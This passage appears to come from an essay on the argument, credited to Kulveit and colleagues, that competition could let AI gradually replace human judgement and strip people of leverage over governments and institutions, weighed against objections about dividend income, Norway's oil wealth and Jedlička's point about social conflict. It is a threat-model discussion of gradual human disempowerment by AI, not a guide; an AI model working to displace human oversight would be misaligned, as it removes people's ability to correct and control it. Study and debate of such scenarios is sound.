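Workers have received around 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, a rough sign of how much the economy still depends on them. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Kulveit and colleagues contrast these governments with states funded by oil, which need little tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

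Padilha worried about a ruler who wants obedient robots, but in this argument competition is enough for machines to replace human judgement, even if nobody wants power. A company that insists on careful human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Expectations can speed up the process. If people think machines will soon do a job, fewer of them train for it and fewer employers teach it, which makes replacing people more necessary. In this way, a whole profession could lose the shared practice that teaches newcomers.

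People might live comfortably, be richer than today and still hold elections, while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what the existing ones meant. In the worst case, people would be unable to get even basic necessities.

Some critics reply that people could live off shares in AI companies, or off taxes on them, and remain in charge because the machines would work for their owners. These critics think the danger comes from machines that do not do what their owners want, or from a few people owning nearly everything. Defenders answer that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, while someone who lives on dividends or a state payment depends on the government to keep protecting that income. Pensioners are already partly in this position, and democracies often treat them generously because they vote. But pensioners also live among working people who expect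 to retire one day and so have a reason to protect pensions.

The comparison with oil states is also inconclusive. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one, so institutions that people build while they have leverage may survive after they lose that leverage.

People also do not fully control their institutions now. Even if most voters wanted a particular company to switch off a data centre, they could not simply order it to, because the law protects companies too. Anyone who claims that people are losing control therefore has to say how much control they had and how to measure it.

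Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict. He says they describe only feedback that makes things worse, and a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, conflicts over new technologies have changed how those technologies developed. People also act on what they expect. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause social upheaval before the technology arrives.

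This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or go unnoticed, but a weaker reason to expect people to win. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate to stop it, and argue that pressure in one area weakens resistance in the others. Defenders of their view compare future voters to the British king, who has no say over the taxes officials collect in his name. Critics point out that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I fought a civil war and was beheaded.

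Opposition to machine decisions is more likely to succeed while institutions still need people. If benefits officials go on strike today, claims pile up and ministers have to negotiate. But once a program has decided every claim for twenty years, a strike would not delay any claims, and the officials could not offer to do the work better themselves.
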